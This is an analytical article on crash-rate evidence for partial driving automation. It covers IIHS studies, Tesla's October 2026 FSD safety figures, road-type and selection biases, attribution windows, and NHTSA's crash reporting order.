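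In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) used police reports from 17 states to study the same models for IIHS. She counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on motorways and similar roads, where these systems should help most. She estimated distance driven from odometer readings and controlled for state, model, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

The effect of partial automation is hard to isolate, mainly because cars that have it usually also have automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only when a crash is imminent. Both studies therefore separated the features. The table shows reductions compared with cars that had none of these features.

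| Cars and type of crash | Emergency features only | With adaptive cruise control | With partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, property damage claims (HLDI) | 8% | No further benefit | No further benefit |
| BMW and Mini, property damage claims (HLDI) | 13% | 25% | No further benefit |
| Nissan, rear-end crashes (Cicchino) | 49% | 54% | 62% |
| Nissan, lane departures (Cicchino) | Not significant | – | 44% |
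| BMW and Mini, lane departures (Cicchino) | Not significant | – | Not significant |

The emergency features for rear-end crashes and property damage are forward collision warning and automatic braking. Those for lane departures are lane departure warning and prevention.

The BMW result does not isolate the effect of adaptive cruise control, because cars with that feature also had better emergency braking. Their braking system used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds. Cicchino therefore left BMW's rear-end crashes out of her study.

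Cicchino's Nissan figures seem to favour partial automation. A reduction of 62% instead of 54% leaves 38 of every 100 crashes instead of 46, or 17% fewer. But the advantage remained when she repeated the analysis on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of it. IIHS (2024) suggests headlights, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the differences in crash rates were largest in the dark.

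Cicchino concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. That is a fair reading, but it isn't evidence of no benefit. Neither study could establish whether the system was on. If drivers use it for 20% of their motorway distance and it halves rear-end crashes while on, total motorway rear-end crashes fall by only 10%, which a study can easily miss. The cars were also five to eleven years old at publication, and newer systems may do better or worse.

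The design's great advantage, however, is that it counts all relevant crashes of a car, whether the system was on or off, so the result doesn't depend on when drivers choose to switch it on.

### Tesla's figures of October 2026

Tesla instead separates the distance its cars travel with the system on from the distance they travel with it off. Tesla Mag reproduces the October edition of Tesla's safety report, which covers twelve months in North America. A major collision is one that fires an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without firing any of these restraints.

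| Driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Manual, older Teslas without them | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| Average American vehicle (estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

With the system on, Teslas had 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles, or about one every 6 million miles. They traveled nine times as far between collisions as the estimated national average, and three times as far as Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as emergency braking.

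With 1,579 events, chance adds a margin of error of only about 5%, so the true figure probably lies between 5.7 and 6.3 million miles. The dispute is about whether the groups are comparable.

### Why nine times is misleading

The first of three problems with the comparison to the national average is the age of the cars. According to Electrek, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average car in the US is 12.8, so many of the older cars lack emergency braking. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* quotes Phil Koopman: "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car."

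Tesla also uses different crash definitions for its own figure and the national one. Its own figure covers crashes that fired a restraint. The national figure, Tesla explains, counts every vehicle involved in a police-reported crash after which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow truck. A bent wheel can make towing necessary even if no airbag fired. Electrek reports that when Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan compared only airbag crashes in both groups, an earlier claim of "10 times safer" fell to about three times, still without adjusting for the difference in age.

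Tesla replies that official figures also leave out crashes. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are not reported to the police. That would make the national crash rate look too low and Tesla's advantage too small. But police are more likely to learn of a crash that requires a tow truck than of a scraped bumper, so unreported crashes probably offset only part of the mismatch.

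Finally, Tesla estimated some of the national figures using data from its own manually driven cars. It had no comparable national count of minor collisions, so it estimated one from the ratio of minor to major collisions in those cars. It split the national average into highway and other roads in the same way. The claims of seven times fewer minor collisions and six times fewer collisions off the highway therefore have the same problems as the first comparison and don't independently support it.

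### Road type and the factor of three

The comparison with manually driven Teslas avoids most of these problems, because it uses the same sensors and the same definition of a crash. But drivers use the system more on highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla published enough data for January to October 2025 to calculate how much this affects the comparison. The figures with the system on are for cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4.

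| Road | Share of distance, system on | Share of distance, manual | Major collisions per million miles, system on | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

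Across all roads, the rate of major collisions is 2.5 times lower with the system on than in manual driving. Applying the manual rates to the roads on which drivers used the system gives a fairer comparison. On those roads, manual driving would have produced about 753 major collisions, compared with the 382 that occurred with the system on, so the factor drops from 2.5 to 2.0.

The bias has probably shrunk since. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) notes that the share of distance driven off the highway rose from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 report. If manual crash rates and the split of manual driving between road types have stayed about the same, adjusting for road type would reduce the October factor from 3.0 to roughly 2.6.

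In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) arrived at a factor of 1.8 from an earlier edition of the report, evidently using the highway figures. The table also gives a factor of 1.8 for highways. The system's measured advantage is smallest on local access roads, at a factor of 1.7, and largest on arterial roads, at 3.2.

### When drivers switch the system on

Road type is only one of the things that differ. A driver may take over in heavy snow, at a confusing junction or when glare disables the system, and any crash that follows more than a few seconds later counts as manual. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the system makes no difference to safety at all, and all cars together drive 100 million kilometres:

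| Conditions | Crashes per million km | Distance, system on | Crashes, system on | Distance, manual | Crashes, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 40 million km | 8 | 40 million km | 8 |
| Difficult | 1.0 | 2 million km | 2 | 18 million km | 18 |
| Total | | 42 million km | 10 | 58 million km | 26 |

In this hypothetical example, the crash rate is 1.9 times as high in manual driving as with the system on, even though the system has no effect on crash risk. Nobody outside Tesla knows how closely the example matches reality. Tesla says it can't control its fleet data for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that readers should not treat the results as causal estimates.

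The drivers and cars may differ as well. People who pay for the system might be older or live where the roads are better. Tesla included only Hardware 4 cars in the group with the system on, but its definition of the manual group has no such limit, so the manual cars are probably older on average.

### The five-second rule

Tesla attributes a collision to the system if it was on at any moment in the five seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault. Koopman objects that drivers sometimes need longer than five seconds to deal with a dangerous situation, and that NHTSA's crash reporting order uses 30 seconds.

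A longer window would add crashes but would probably not remove the whole difference. At the manual rate, 9.48 billion miles would produce about 4,670 major collisions. For the system to be no better than manual driving, nearly 3,100 crashes would have to have happened between five and 30 seconds after a switch-off, about twice as many as Tesla counted within five seconds. As with the 15-second window in NHTSA's investigation, some of the added crashes would have little to do with the system. Tesla could resolve the question by publishing the counts for both windows.

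### Drivers who prevent crashes

Even a fair comparison would measure the software and its supervising driver together. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 errors that would otherwise cause a major collision, the software alone would have a major collision about every 60,000 miles, far more often than people driving manually. Tesla attributes its low collision rates partly to drivers taking over when necessary.

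Crash rates for the driver and system together are the right measure for a Level 2 system, because the driver is part of the design. But they don't directly measure how safe the car would be without supervision. Describing the results as "safer than a human" is also wrong, because a human is present on both sides of the comparison.

### Which criticisms still hold

Koopman listed more than a dozen weaknesses in the November 2025 edition. Tesla has since published more detail, which answers some of them.

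| Criticism | What Tesla has published since | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear what counts as a highway | Four defined road classes, with collision rates for each | Largely answered |
| Drivers use the system in easier conditions | A statement that Tesla cannot control for them | Yes |
| Airbag crashes compared with tow-aways | A justification, but no correction | Yes, for the factor of nine |
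| Severe crashes can destroy the car's data link | An acknowledgement that some events may be missing | Yes, mainly for the factor of nine |
| No figures for deaths | None in the October table | Yes |
| No independent review | A statement that Tesla and RDW audited the 2024 and 2025 collision data | Partly |

Koopman thinks lost data make the system look safer, because the worst crashes are missing from the count. That is true when the system's crash rate is compared with government records. Within Tesla's fleet, though, crashes during manual driving can also destroy the data link, so the effect mostly cancels out unless crashes with the system on tend to be more violent.

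The audit took several months and checked, among other things, whether Tesla had attributed collisions to the right type of driving and had counted none twice. This makes the counts more credible, but the audit cannot show that drivers used the system under the same conditions as when they drove manually, because no fleet-level data exist for that comparison.

Koopman concluded that nothing useful follows from Tesla's report, and that a fair comparison might find the system more dangerous or less. He is right about the national comparison. The road-class data now justify a somewhat more favourable view of the other comparison, because a difference of about a factor of two remains after adjustment for road type, in the direction Tesla claims. But easier conditions could plausibly account for much or all of that difference.

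### What the Standing General Order collects

Under its Standing General Order, the American regulator NHTSA requires manufacturers to report crashes of cars using a Level 2 system, but not how many such cars are on the road or how far they drive. Crash rates therefore can't be calculated from these reports alone. If one manufacturer's cars crash 100 times in a billion kilometres and another's crash 10 times in 50 million, the second has a tenth of the crashes but twice the crash rate.

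Crash counts can easily mislead when they are not compared with distance driven. Motorhead's newsletter reports that Tesla crashes in which an airbag fired rose in the first nine months of 2026 by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% elsewhere, to 414. It concludes that the system has become less safe, but use of the system also grew quickly. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles for the February edition of Tesla's report, or one per 5.3 million miles. By October the distance had more than doubled and the rate had improved to one per 6.0 million miles. Each edition covers twelve months, so the average could hide a recent decline in safety, but the crash counts alone do not establish one.

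In a letter published in June (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect data on distance driven, number of vehicles, road type and operating conditions. They also want reports of events without a crash, such as traffic violations and near misses with children, and object to Tesla redacting details of its crashes. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for comparing manufacturers. The order can serve that purpose without distance data, since a handful of similar crashes is enough to start an investigation. But as long as NHTSA doesn't collect distances, only manufacturers can calculate a crash rate, and they choose what to compare it with.

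### More data, same bias

In the invented example, in which the system had no effect, there were 10 crashes with the system on and 26 without. With so few crashes, the 95% range for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.9 to 3.9. A careful analyst would correctly conclude that the system might make no difference.

If the cars drive 100 times as far under the same conditions, there are 1,000 crashes with the system on and 2,600 without, and the range narrows to between 1.75 and 2.03. The analyst would now rule out the correct answer with great confidence, because the extra distance reduces the random error but not the bias. Even billions of miles of driving therefore do not answer the objection that drivers use the system in easier conditions.

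A randomised trial would remove this bias. Tesla could give free access to the system to 500,000 randomly chosen owners, withhold it from another 500,000, and count all major collisions in both groups, whether or not the system was on. At 12,000 miles a year per car and one collision per two million miles, the group without access would have about 3,000 collisions in a year. If access reduced collisions by a tenth, the other group would have 300 fewer, about four times the difference that chance typically produces. The result would apply to the software versions the cars ran that year.
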